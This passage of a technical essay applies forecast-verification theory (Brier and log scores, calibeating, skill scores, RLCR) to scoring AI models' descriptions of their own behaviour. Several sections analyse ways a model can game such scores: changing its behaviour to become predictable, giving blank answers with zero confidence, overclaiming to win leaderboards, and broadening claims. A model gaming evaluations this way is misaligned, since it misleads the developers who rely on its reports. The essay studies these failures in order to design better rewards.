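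A model that always gives 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.5² = 0.25. A model that gives 10% for maths is off by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.9 in the tenth, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The calculation gives the same score for ethics. The Brier score therefore distinguishes the two forecasts, which expected calibration error cannot do.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

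Murphy worked out where the difference of 0.16 comes from in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put all the cases with the same stated probability *P* into one group, and let *o* be the share of them in which the event happened. The average squared error in the group is

*o*(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *o*)*P*² = (*P* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second term would remain even if the forecaster had stated *o* exactly, because outcomes within the group still vary.

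Let *ō* be the share of events across all cases. The average of *o* over the groups, weighted by size, is *ō*, so the average of *o*(1 − *o*) equals *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus the average of (*o* − *ō*)². Putting this together gives

Brier score = average of (*P* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

These terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures error, despite its name, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much outcome rates differ between cases given different forecasts, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. In the running example, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecast.

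| Stated chance of giving way | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% maths, 90% ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30% maths, 70% ethics | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0% maths, 100% ethics | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 90% maths, 10% ethics | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The first two rows differ only in resolution. In the fourth, rounding to 0 and 100% now worsens the score by 0.01, whereas it improved the score when chance agreement was subtracted. The forecasts in the last row are all backwards but still get full resolution, because resolution depends on how the forecasts sort the cases, not on their numerical values.

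Zhu and Ebert note in their forecast-verification guide that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution. A developer with records of the model's behaviour can learn that "30%" means 10%, but no such correction can turn a "50%" given for both maths and ethics into separate figures. Reliability still matters to users without those records, because they can't correct the numbers.

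A low Brier score does not prove that a forecast is informative either. A model that gives way once in a hundred cases, and forecasts a 1% chance every time, scores 0.0099. That is about nine times better than 0.09, though its forecasts have no resolution. A score should be compared with that of a forecast anyone could have made for the same cases.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert shows that resolution compares a model's forecasts with a constant forecast at the overall rate. It is the Brier score of the constant forecast minus the score of the model's forecasts after recalibration. Siegert also recommends using a reference that is harder to beat where one is available. In a test on European summer temperatures, which used a similar score, the forecasts' advantage fell from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin when the reference took account of the previous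 summer's temperature.

For self-descriptions, a harder reference could be the average behaviour of other models. Suppose other models give way on 20% of maths questions and 80% of ethics questions. Using those figures as a forecast for our model gives a Brier score of 0.10. The model's own figures of 10% and 90% improve on this by only 0.01, so 0.15 of the original 0.16 improvement came from a pattern true of models in general.

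### Refinement and sharpness

Resolution measures how informative a forecast is. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a score. They call forecaster A at least as *refined* as forecaster B if adding randomness to A's forecasts could produce calibrated forecasts with the same pattern as B's.

For instance, suppose someone replaces each "10%" forecast with "40%" five times in eight and with "60%" otherwise, and does the reverse with each "90%". Events now happen in 40% of the cases marked "40%", so the new forecasts are still calibrated, but their Brier score has risen to 0.24. Nobody can recover the original forecasts from the new ones alone. The forecaster who always states the overall rate is at the bottom of the ordering, and DeGroot and Fienberg call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already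 knows that rate. The forecaster at the top says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. In *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, Syrjänen (2025) proposes an index that, for a yes-or-no event, equals the gap between the probabilities of yes and no. It is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 0.8 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. A model that gives a 90% chance to events that happen 10% of the time is just as sharp as one that correctly gives them 10%, so scoring on sharpness alone would reward unwarranted confidence. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

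If a model reports how often it gives way and its forecasts are calibrated, each forecast equals the outcome rate in its group, so the variance of the forecasts is their resolution. Forecasts have to be compared on the same cases. A model that gives way 1% of the time and always forecasts 1% has a sharpness of 0.98, but its forecasts have no variance, so they do not separate one case from another.

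The principle is less reliable when the model forecasts a quantity, such as the length of its reply. Gneiting and Resin (2021) note in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that calibration is a single concept for yes-or-no outcomes, but that a general theory for real-valued outcomes has been elusive. Calibration for such outcomes can be tested in several ways, and an overconfident forecaster can pass one of the tests.

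*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives an example that can be adapted to reply lengths. Suppose every reply is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 1,000 words, so the ideal forecast spreads its probability evenly over that range. Another forecaster alternates between predicting 0 to 500 words and 500 to 1,000. Each of these forecasts has a quarter of the ideal forecast's variance (1/48 against 1/12, taking the full range as 1), but the reply falls outside the predicted range half the time.

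Both forecasts pass a test called exceedance calibration. For any given length, the test takes the probability that each reply's forecast puts below it, then finds the length that has the same probability below it in the true distribution. Averaged over the replies, these lengths must equal the given length. For 250 words, the first forecast puts 50% below, which corresponds to 500 words in the true distribution. The second puts 0% below, which corresponds to 0 words. The average is 250, and the averages for all other lengths match too.

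Nobody can run that test on real data, because it needs the true probabilities. Marginal calibration is easier to check, since it requires only that the forecasts, averaged over many occasions, match the overall spread of outcomes. A model could pass by naming a random 100-word band before each reply. Its forecasts would look far more precise than the ideal forecaster's but would be wrong nine times in ten.

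Probabilistic calibration, a widely used test, also has this weakness. It requires outcomes to land in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other fraction. Forecasters who pass it can be sharper on average than the ideal, according to a counterexample that Machete gives and that Pal published a year after offering a proof of the opposite in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (2009). Evaluators should therefore score each range a model reports against the outcome it was meant to predict.

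### Passing the test without knowing anything

A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated only if the model gives way half the time. But even when the behaviour keeps changing, a calibration test may not catch a forecaster who knows nothing about it.

Any forecaster who follows a fixed rule will fail a calibration test if the behaviour is chosen to defeat that rule. *U-Calibration* (2023) describes an adversary who knows the rule, prevents the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and makes it happen whenever the forecast is lower. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

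In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. The adversary may know the method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose the next outcome without seeing the random draw. The forecaster's stated probabilities then come as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the adversary does.

A later, simpler version shows how this is possible. The forecaster chooses from a set of percentages, such as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, and records how often events happen when each one is forecast. A figure has been too low if events happened more often than that, and too high if they happened less often. Since 0 can never be too high and 100 can never be too low, there must be two neighbours, such as 49 and 50, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, unless some figure has been exactly right.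 The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds that make their past errors cancel on average. Whatever happens next, the small gap between neighbours limits how much the errors can build up.

A little vagueness can replace the randomness. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), a forecaster that doesn't randomize can guarantee calibration if it states both neighbouring values and the judge uses whichever turns out better.

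A model that learned the outcome after each forecast could follow such a recipe using only its past forecasts and results. It would not need to know anything about what makes it give way, so good calibration alone is not evidence of self-knowledge. A model that answers new questions about itself without learning how its earlier answers turned out cannot follow the recipe, so good calibration would need another explanation. It may simply give the same well-chosen probability every time.

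### Calibeating

An expert who adopted one of these procedures would have to ignore everything they knew. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing that expertise. In Murphy's terms, this means bringing the reliability error to zero without reducing resolution. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecast beats the old Brier score by at least the old calibration error.

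Forecasts are easy to calibrate in hindsight. If a model said "30%" and reversed its answer in 10% of those cases, changing every "30%" to 10% calibrates them. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do nearly as well while still making forecasts, by replacing each stated figure with the share of earlier cases with that figure in which the event occurred. For example, after twenty forecasts of "30%" and two reversals, the next "30%" becomes 10%.

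This correction works for any sequence of behaviour, even one that an adversary chooses. If a model states only two different probabilities over a thousand cases, its corrected Brier score is at most about 0.016 higher than it would be if the correction were made with hindsight. The model that says 30% and 70% improves from 0.13 towards 0.09, and the model that gets everything backwards improves from 0.73 towards the same score. The model that always says 50% stays at about 0.25.

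The stated figures only sort cases into groups, so words would work just as well. If a model uses "rarely" for maths and "usually" for ethics, its record can supply a figure for each word, such as 10% and 90%. If it uses "sometimes" for both, the record supplies only one figure, 50%. This method can score verbal descriptions that a yes-or-no judge would always pass, as long as someone first sorts the wording into a fixed set of labels. Like the statistical matching in the previous section, it ignores what the words mean, so a model that swapped "rarely" and "usually" would get the same corrected score.

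The labels also have to recur. Suppose a model states 200 slightly different percentages around 50%, one for each question. Each group then contains a single case, whose outcome rate is 0 or 1, so resolution appears to reach its maximum of 0.25. The reliability error also rises to about 0.25, so the Brier score stays near 0.25. Resolution reported alone would look like perfect self-knowledge. The running correction avoids this problem because it uses only a label's past outcomes, and a new label has none.

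### Which guarantees carry over to other scores

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Different users in effect apply different rules, depending on what they do with a forecast. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) work out which guarantees still hold when the rule changes.

If the calibration error under the Brier score shrinks to zero, it also shrinks to zero under every other bounded proper scoring rule. (The log score is unbounded, so this result does not cover it.) If someone acts on calibrated percentages as if they were true, no fixed change in how they respond to each percentage would have served them better in the long run. Even a constant "50%" is safe to take at face value if it is calibrated for the cases the user faces.

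Calibeating under one proper scoring rule does not necessarily carry over to another. In Foster and Hart's counterexample, adapted here to reversals, a model reverses its answer on five questions out of ten. Forecaster B says 20% on five questions, one of which brings a reversal, and 80% on the other five, four of which do. Forecaster C says 0% on two questions and 100% on two more, correctly each time, and 50% on the remaining six, half of which bring a reversal. Both are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but B does slightly better under the spherical score, which is also proper. B is also more useful to someone who only needs yes-or-no guesses, because B's forecasts lead to eight correct guesses and C's to seven.

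The ranking can change because neither forecaster is more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense. So a developer who picks between two calibrated self-descriptions by resolution is also choosing which users to favour.

A stricter correction avoids the problem by requiring the new forecasts to be calibrated within each combination of old and new forecast. The model held firm whenever B's forecast was 20% and C's was 50%, and it gave way whenever B's was 80% and C's was 50%. Someone who knew both forecasts and the record of each combination could have predicted all ten cases. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated in this way score at least as well as the original ones under any bounded proper scoring rule, up to an arbitrarily small error. For a model's self-reports, this means checking that the corrected percentages are accurate among cases where the model gave the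 same original answer, as well as overall.

The simple running average gives a weaker guarantee. That guarantee extends to rules whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast, but it may not hold for a user who acts on a threshold. Suppose a model alternates between holding firm and giving way, and always describes itself with the word "sometimes". The running average is 50% before each time it holds firm and below 50% before each time it gives way. A user who expects a reversal whenever the average is at least 50% will be wrong every time, while always making the same guess would be right half the time.

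## How do proper scoring rules reward commitment, and where do they fail?

The Brier score rates forecasts of 10% for maths and 90% for ethics above a constant 50%. It also gives a model no reason to move those figures towards safer ones, because it is *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The stricter condition matters because a score that gives every forecast the same mark is also proper.

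### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose a model believes that it will drop its answer with probability *q*, but reports *p*. If it drops the answer, its Brier score is (1 − *p*)², and if it holds firm, the score is *p*². The score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The honest report is therefore the single best one, and any other raises the expected score by the square of its distance from *q*. Murphy's decomposition uses the same algebra, with a frequency in place of the belief.

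Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of the unsquared absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 10%. Its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if it reports 10%, but only 0.10 if it reports 0%. Rounding improved the score earlier for the same reason. When the scorer turned percentages into random yes-or-no predictions, the chance that a prediction disagreed with the outcome was equal to the absolute difference.

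Brier designed his score to discourage hedging, but according to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), John McCarthy was the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956.

### The log score

The other widely used proper rule is the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. A forecast of 10% for maths scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 when the model holds firm and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 when it gives way, for an average of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. The average score for ethics is the same.

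| Stated chance of giving way | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% maths, 90% ethics | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 30% maths, 70% ethics | 0.13 | 0.441 |
| 0% maths, 100% ethics | 0.10 | infinite |
| 50% always | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 90% maths, 10% ethics | 0.73 | 2.083 |

Both rules rank the accurate specific forecast above the vague one, and the vague one well above the specific forecast that swaps the subjects. That order seems right, since a user with no information about the model is better off than one with false information.

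A model that is unsure which way the pattern goes should commit only partly. Suppose it is 75% sure that ethics is the weak subject. Stating 10% and 90% would give an expected Brier score of 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.25, the same as stating 50% throughout. Its honest probability for ethics is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Stating 30% and 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, the best available.

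The Brier and log scores differ most on rare behaviour. If a model leaks a secret in 1% of conversations but puts the chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, its average Brier score rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100, while its average log score rises from 0.056 to 0.092 (lower is better). Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in an earlier version of their report, explain this kind of difference by considering the people who use a forecast. Each user acts once the probability passes some threshold, and a proper score adds up the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 100%. The log score is therefore the more demanding test of a claim like "I almost never leak secrets", but a model that says "never" and then leaks once receives an infinite penalty that no later success can reduce.

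The log score has a practical advantage when there are many possible outcomes, because it needs only the probability of the one that occurred. The abstract of *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* says that effectively only one proper score has this property.

### Scoring prose through a reader's forecasts

Proper scoring rules require probabilities, but most self-descriptions are prose. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scoring what a reader comes to believe. A model writes a paragraph on a topic. The reader then gets a factual question about that topic and assigns probabilities to the possible answers, using only the paragraph. The model's reward is the log of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

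Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs in reply to the same request, and a larger model summarised them in one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence that reflected how often it had appeared. Llama then learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded paragraphs that led to good forecasts. Human readers would have been too slow, so the researchers trained two models to take their place. One lists the answers a paragraph mentions, and the other gives each a probability.

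On held-out trivia questions, people who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions. Band and colleagues also found that the model's stated confidences covered a wide range and followed actual accuracy closely, so it was not just attaching its average accuracy to every claim.

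The same method could score self-descriptions if the questions were about the model's own behaviour. A reader told only "I sometimes give way" can achieve an expected log loss of 0.693 at best, while a reader told how the model behaves on each of the two subjects can reach 0.325. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mutual information between the subject and the model's behaviour. *BOW* (2025) proves a general version of this result for a setup where one model writes a text and a scorer predicts the next word of a document from that text alone. If the scorer is roughly calibrated, maximising the expected log score also maximises the information the text carries about the word.

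The closest attempt for self-descriptions is the jury in *Self-CTRL*, but the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on. Band's results make it seem less likely that the idea itself was at fault, although the readers in Band's work had an easier job because many of the paragraphs stated percentages outright.

### Choosing an easier question

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty about a question that someone has already fixed. Höltgen points out that in rain forecasting, the choices of how much rain counts as rain and where to measure it lie outside the prediction itself. The weather service makes those choices before the forecaster says anything, whereas a model writing a free description of itself makes the equivalent choices as it writes.

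Suppose that when a user objects to a maths answer, a model keeps its answer 60% of the time, softens it 30% of the time and drops it 10% of the time. The model has accurate information about these rates and reports them honestly, but the report can be at any level of detail.

| What the model forecasts | Honest forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Holds firm, softens or drops | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.898 |
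| Drops or does not drop | 10%, 90% | 0.325 |
| Responds in some way | 100% | 0 |

The coarser forecasts tell the user less and score better. Under the log score, merging outcomes never worsens a forecast's score, whether or not the forecast is honest. If a forecaster gives two outcomes the probabilities *a* and *b* and then merges them, the merged outcome has probability *a* + *b*. When either of the two occurs, the penalty changes from −ln *a* or −ln *b* to −ln(*a* + *b*), which is never larger. When any other outcome occurs, the penalty stays the same. The average score therefore cannot worsen either. This is the same set argument made about broad descriptions, and it applies here even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

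A proper score penalises vagueness about *when* a behaviour happens. A model that gives one figure for maths and ethics together, instead of one for each, raises its penalty from 0.325 to 0.693. But the score rewards vagueness about *what* the behaviour is, so a description like "I respond thoughtfully when challenged" could score very well.

Band and colleagues used both kinds of scoring. In the trivia tests, the questions were set before the model wrote its paragraphs. If a question asks for a year and the paragraph says only "in the 1990s", the reader has to spread probability over ten years, which lowers the score. In a further test, the model wrote biographies and the evaluators checked each claim in them, so the model chose which questions it was scored on. The model from the first training stage, which had learned only from the summaries, was more accurate here than the one trained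 for factual correctness. This surprised Band and colleagues, who attributed it to a higher share of claims that were less precise but still true.

The method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) is designed to widen claims in this way. It samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and starts with the most common group, then adds the nearest alternatives. If a model usually gives 2020 as the date of Brexit, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. A language model then writes a claim that covers the enlarged set. Tests on separate data determine how wide the sets must be to keep errors below a chosen limit.

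A user who can set that limit may find this useful, and a broad claim is often easier to act on than a precise one with "possibly" in front. But by design, the accuracy measure does not penalize general answers. On a hard set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the much larger GPT-4o. Since the smaller model could broaden its answers, the scores are weak evidence of which model knew more.

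An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the outcomes in advance, in as much detail as matters to users. If the evaluator merges outcomes for convenience, a false report can score as well as the true one. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, describe scores that depend on only one feature of a forecast, such as its average or the chance of passing a threshold. These scores are proper but not strictly proper. For example, if the evaluator records only whether the model dropped its answer, a false report of 30%, 60% and 10% scores the same as the true 60%, 30% and 10%. Fixing the outcomes also has a drawback compared with free text, because a model may know something about itself that nobody thought to ask. A later section looks at penalizing breadth directly, for example by scoring the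 width of a stated range.

### Comparing models that are not equally predictable

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations. Two models answering identical questions about themselves do not meet this condition, because each forecasts its own behaviour.

The model from the first section that gives way half the time on everything can do no better than a Brier score of 0.25. The model with the gap between maths and ethics gets the same score by hiding the gap, so a table of raw scores would rank complete self-knowledge level with complete evasion. (A model could also improve its raw score by behaving more predictably, which the next section takes up.)

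Weather forecasters usually correct for this with a *skill score*, which compares a forecast with a reference that takes no skill to produce:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0. Against a reference that always forecasts 50%, the forecasts of 10% and 90% have a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

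Gneiting and Raftery note that dividing by the reference's score generally makes the resulting score improper. The problem comes from calculating the reference on the same cases as the forecast. Suppose an evaluator asks one maths and one ethics question at a time, and uses the share of reversals in that pair as the reference. When the model reverses its answer to both questions or to neither, the reference is perfect and the division is by zero, so the evaluator discards the pair. In the remaining pairs, reversals on ethics alone outnumber reversals on maths alone by 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1. The best report is now about 1% for maths and 99% for ethics, with an expected skill of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the honest report of 10% and 90%.

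Two cases are an extreme example, and Murphy showed in the 1970s that the advantage of hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson give a simpler solution, which is to take the reference from separate data, so that it is a constant and the skill score stays proper. Evaluators can also subtract the reference's score from the forecast's score instead of dividing, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change what a forecaster should report. Subtraction leaves the scale uneven, though. A model that gives way 1% of the time can improve on its reference by at most 0.0099, however accurately it predicts its own behavior.

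Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual cases can give every uninformative description zero. Under a strictly proper score, if a model gives way half the time, a constant forecast of 50% must beat every other constant forecast. "Always 30%" therefore scores worse (0.29 versus 0.25 under the Brier score), although it is no less informative. Subtracting chance agreement, as in an earlier section, does give such descriptions zero, but it rewards rounding. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest asking whether a forecast beats the *best* score that an unskilled forecaster could get.

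### Small errors cost little

If a model assigns a 70% probability to an outcome but reports 60%, its expected Brier score rises by 0.1² = 0.01, from 0.21 to 0.22. Its expected log score rises by 0.022, from 0.611 to 0.632. Because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, the first steps towards vagueness are penalised least. Reporting 20% instead of 10%, or 80% instead of 90%, adds 0.01 to the expected score, while reporting 50% in either case adds 0.16.

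A difference of 0.01 is also hard to detect. In the 30% of cases where the model holds firm, the dishonest report of 60% scores better than the honest one. An evaluator would need about 340 independent cases for the honest report's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. During training, any other reward that gave more than 0.01 for sounding ten points less certain would outweigh the scoring rule.

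Penalizing a model for moving away from its earlier version can keep it vague without anyone intending it. Band and colleagues used such a penalty to keep the writer from exploiting their stand-in reader. Suppose a model starts out vague, giving a constant 50% forecast in 99 samples out of 100 and a specific forecast in one. The specific forecast's log score is 0.368 higher. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the specific forecast by e^(0.368/0.1), or about 40, so it gives that forecast only about 29% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would give it every time.

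In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out this penalty for that reason. They trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, each under a different strictly proper rule, and tested them on 965 more. If training had reached the optimum, all five versions would have given the same forecasts.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score (nats) | Expected calibration error |
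|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it puts nearly all its weight on thresholds around 50%. A threshold of 10% gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one at 50%, so a model trained on this rule gains almost nothing by distinguishing 5% from 15%, even though the rule is strictly proper. Pic and colleagues make the same point theoretically, showing that strict propriety identifies the best forecast but guarantees nothing about forecasts close to it. The small gaps between the other rules are less certain than Beta(8,8)'s last place, because Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once.

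### When forecasters compete

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but honesty may not be the best strategy when the prize depends on beating others. Suppose a hundred forecasters all believe that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a draw for first place. If one of them instead says 100% every time, that forecaster has a worse expected Brier score, 0.30 against 0.21, but comes first outright whenever at least nine of the ten events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. A public leaderboard of self-knowledge would create the same incentive if it had few questions and only the winner got attention.

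Training methods that compare each sampled answer with the rest of its group, such as the one in *Self-CTRL*, can create this kind of contest. Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Turtel and colleagues avoided that division because it scales rewards differently in each group.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can train a model to be overconfident, even when the reward is a strictly proper score. Suppose a model gives way on 90% of ethics questions, and half its sampled forecasts are 90% and half are 100%. When the model gives way, the 100% forecasts receive a slightly smaller penalty than the 90% forecasts (0 against 0.01). When it holds firm, their penalty is larger by a much wider margin (1 against 0.81), which makes the honest 90% forecast better on average. After division by the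 standard deviation, however, the better forecast always counts as +1 and the worse one as −1, so the 100% forecasts gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and training favours them.

### Errors between the words and the numbers

A reader who turns prose into probabilities adds errors of their own. "I give way on ethics and not on maths" contains no numbers. For the same behaviour, the log score is 0.346 if the reader takes this description to mean 5% and 95%, and 0.470 if they take it to mean 1% and 99%. A reader who takes it literally, as 0% and 100%, will eventually produce an infinite penalty. Band and colleagues found that both human and simulated readers sometimes gave the right answer zero probability, so they evaluated their models with calibration error and accuracy, although they had trained them with the log score.

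Stating confidence as a number reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues observe that "I think there is an 80% chance" could mean that the model is 80% sure or that such answers are correct 80% of the time, and these can differ. Band and colleagues leave open how closely people and models agree on what less definite phrases mean.

The scoring rule is proper for the reader's forecast, so what the writer learns depends on how the reader interprets words. Suppose the stand-in reader takes "rarely" to mean 25% and "almost never" to mean 10%. A model that believes 10% will score better by writing "almost never". Training would then fit the model's vocabulary to one reader's habits, and other people could come away with the wrong figure. Testing with readers who took no part in training, as Band and colleagues did, can check for this.

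When the reader is a language model, even extracting its forecast can go wrong. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a model writes a short note about a passage, answers a multiple-choice question from the note alone, and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. Evaluators can extract the forecast by taking the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of numbers as its next words and rescaling them to add up to one. This always produces a figure, even if the model would have written something else, and in that experiment the forecasts were indistinguishable from chance. A similar method did work for a different measure, in which the model judges whether an answer is true or false, so evaluators have to test each readout. Otherwise they could conclude that a self-description is uninformative when the problem is how they extracted the forecast.

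## What happens when the model controls the behaviour it predicts?

A weather forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain cannot make it rain, but a model that predicts it will give way on 90% of ethics questions can then give way on all of them. The theory of proper scoring rules does not cover forecasters who can influence what they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy, writing about honest forecasts in 1956, assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

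### Scoring well by becoming predictable

If a model gives way with probability *q* and its stated prediction is also *q*, its expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*). A weather forecaster can't reduce this term, because it comes from the variability of the weather, but a model can reduce it by changing its behaviour so that *q* moves closer to 0 or 1.

In the running example, honest forecasts of 10% for maths and 90% for ethics score 0.09. The model could get a perfect score of 0 without any gain in self-knowledge, either by always giving way and forecasting 100% or by never giving way and forecasting 0%.

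Scoring resolution instead would reward a model for making its behaviour differ more between subjects. A model that always gives way has zero resolution, because its outcome rates are the same for every subject. But the model in the example could raise its resolution from 0.16 to the maximum of 0.25 by never giving way on maths and always giving way on ethics.

More predictable behaviour is only sometimes better. A model would improve if it stopped dropping correct maths answers and get worse if it dropped every ethics answer, but its Brier score would improve by the same amount in both cases.

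This matters because the same network produces both the description and the behaviour, and training on one can shift the other. For example, Blandfort and Pawar's finetuning on self-reports made Gemma behave more like other models.

### Stated confidence and deliberate mistakes

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in models that answer a question and state the probability that their answer is right. Such a model can't make itself know more while answering, but it can easily make its answer wrong, for example by leaving it blank.

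Suppose a model's only reward is minus its Brier score. An answer that is certain to be right, reported at 100% confidence, gets 0, and so does an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported at 70%, gets −0.21 on average. The model therefore gets a higher reward for leaving the answer blank and reporting 0% confidence than for giving an answer that is probably right and reporting 70% confidence.

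Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They started with a model they had already trained to answer correctly. It got 63% of questions right on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. After they trained it on the Brier score alone, it got 0% right. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect.

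### Adding a reward for being right

Their remedy, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), adds one point for a correct answer. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states a confidence of *q*, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The first term is worth *p* on average. The second costs (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as in the earlier derivation of propriety. The expected reward is therefore

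*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)² = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)².

Whatever answer the model gives, its best report is *q* = *p*, which gives a score of *p*². This score increases with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

This result depends on the scoring rule and its weight. The table gives the expected reward for an honestly reported answer under four schemes.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and log score | Correctness and double Brier |
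|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.188 | 0.063 | −0.312 | −0.125 |
| 50% | −0.250 | 0.250 | −0.193 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.188 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0, so the model scores higher by getting the question wrong on purpose. Doubling the weight of the Brier term causes the same problem at lower probabilities. An answer with a 25% chance of being right then gets 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = −0.125.

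Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence *q*, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by no more than the bonus for being right. Under the Brier score, the difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. Under the log score, the difference grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

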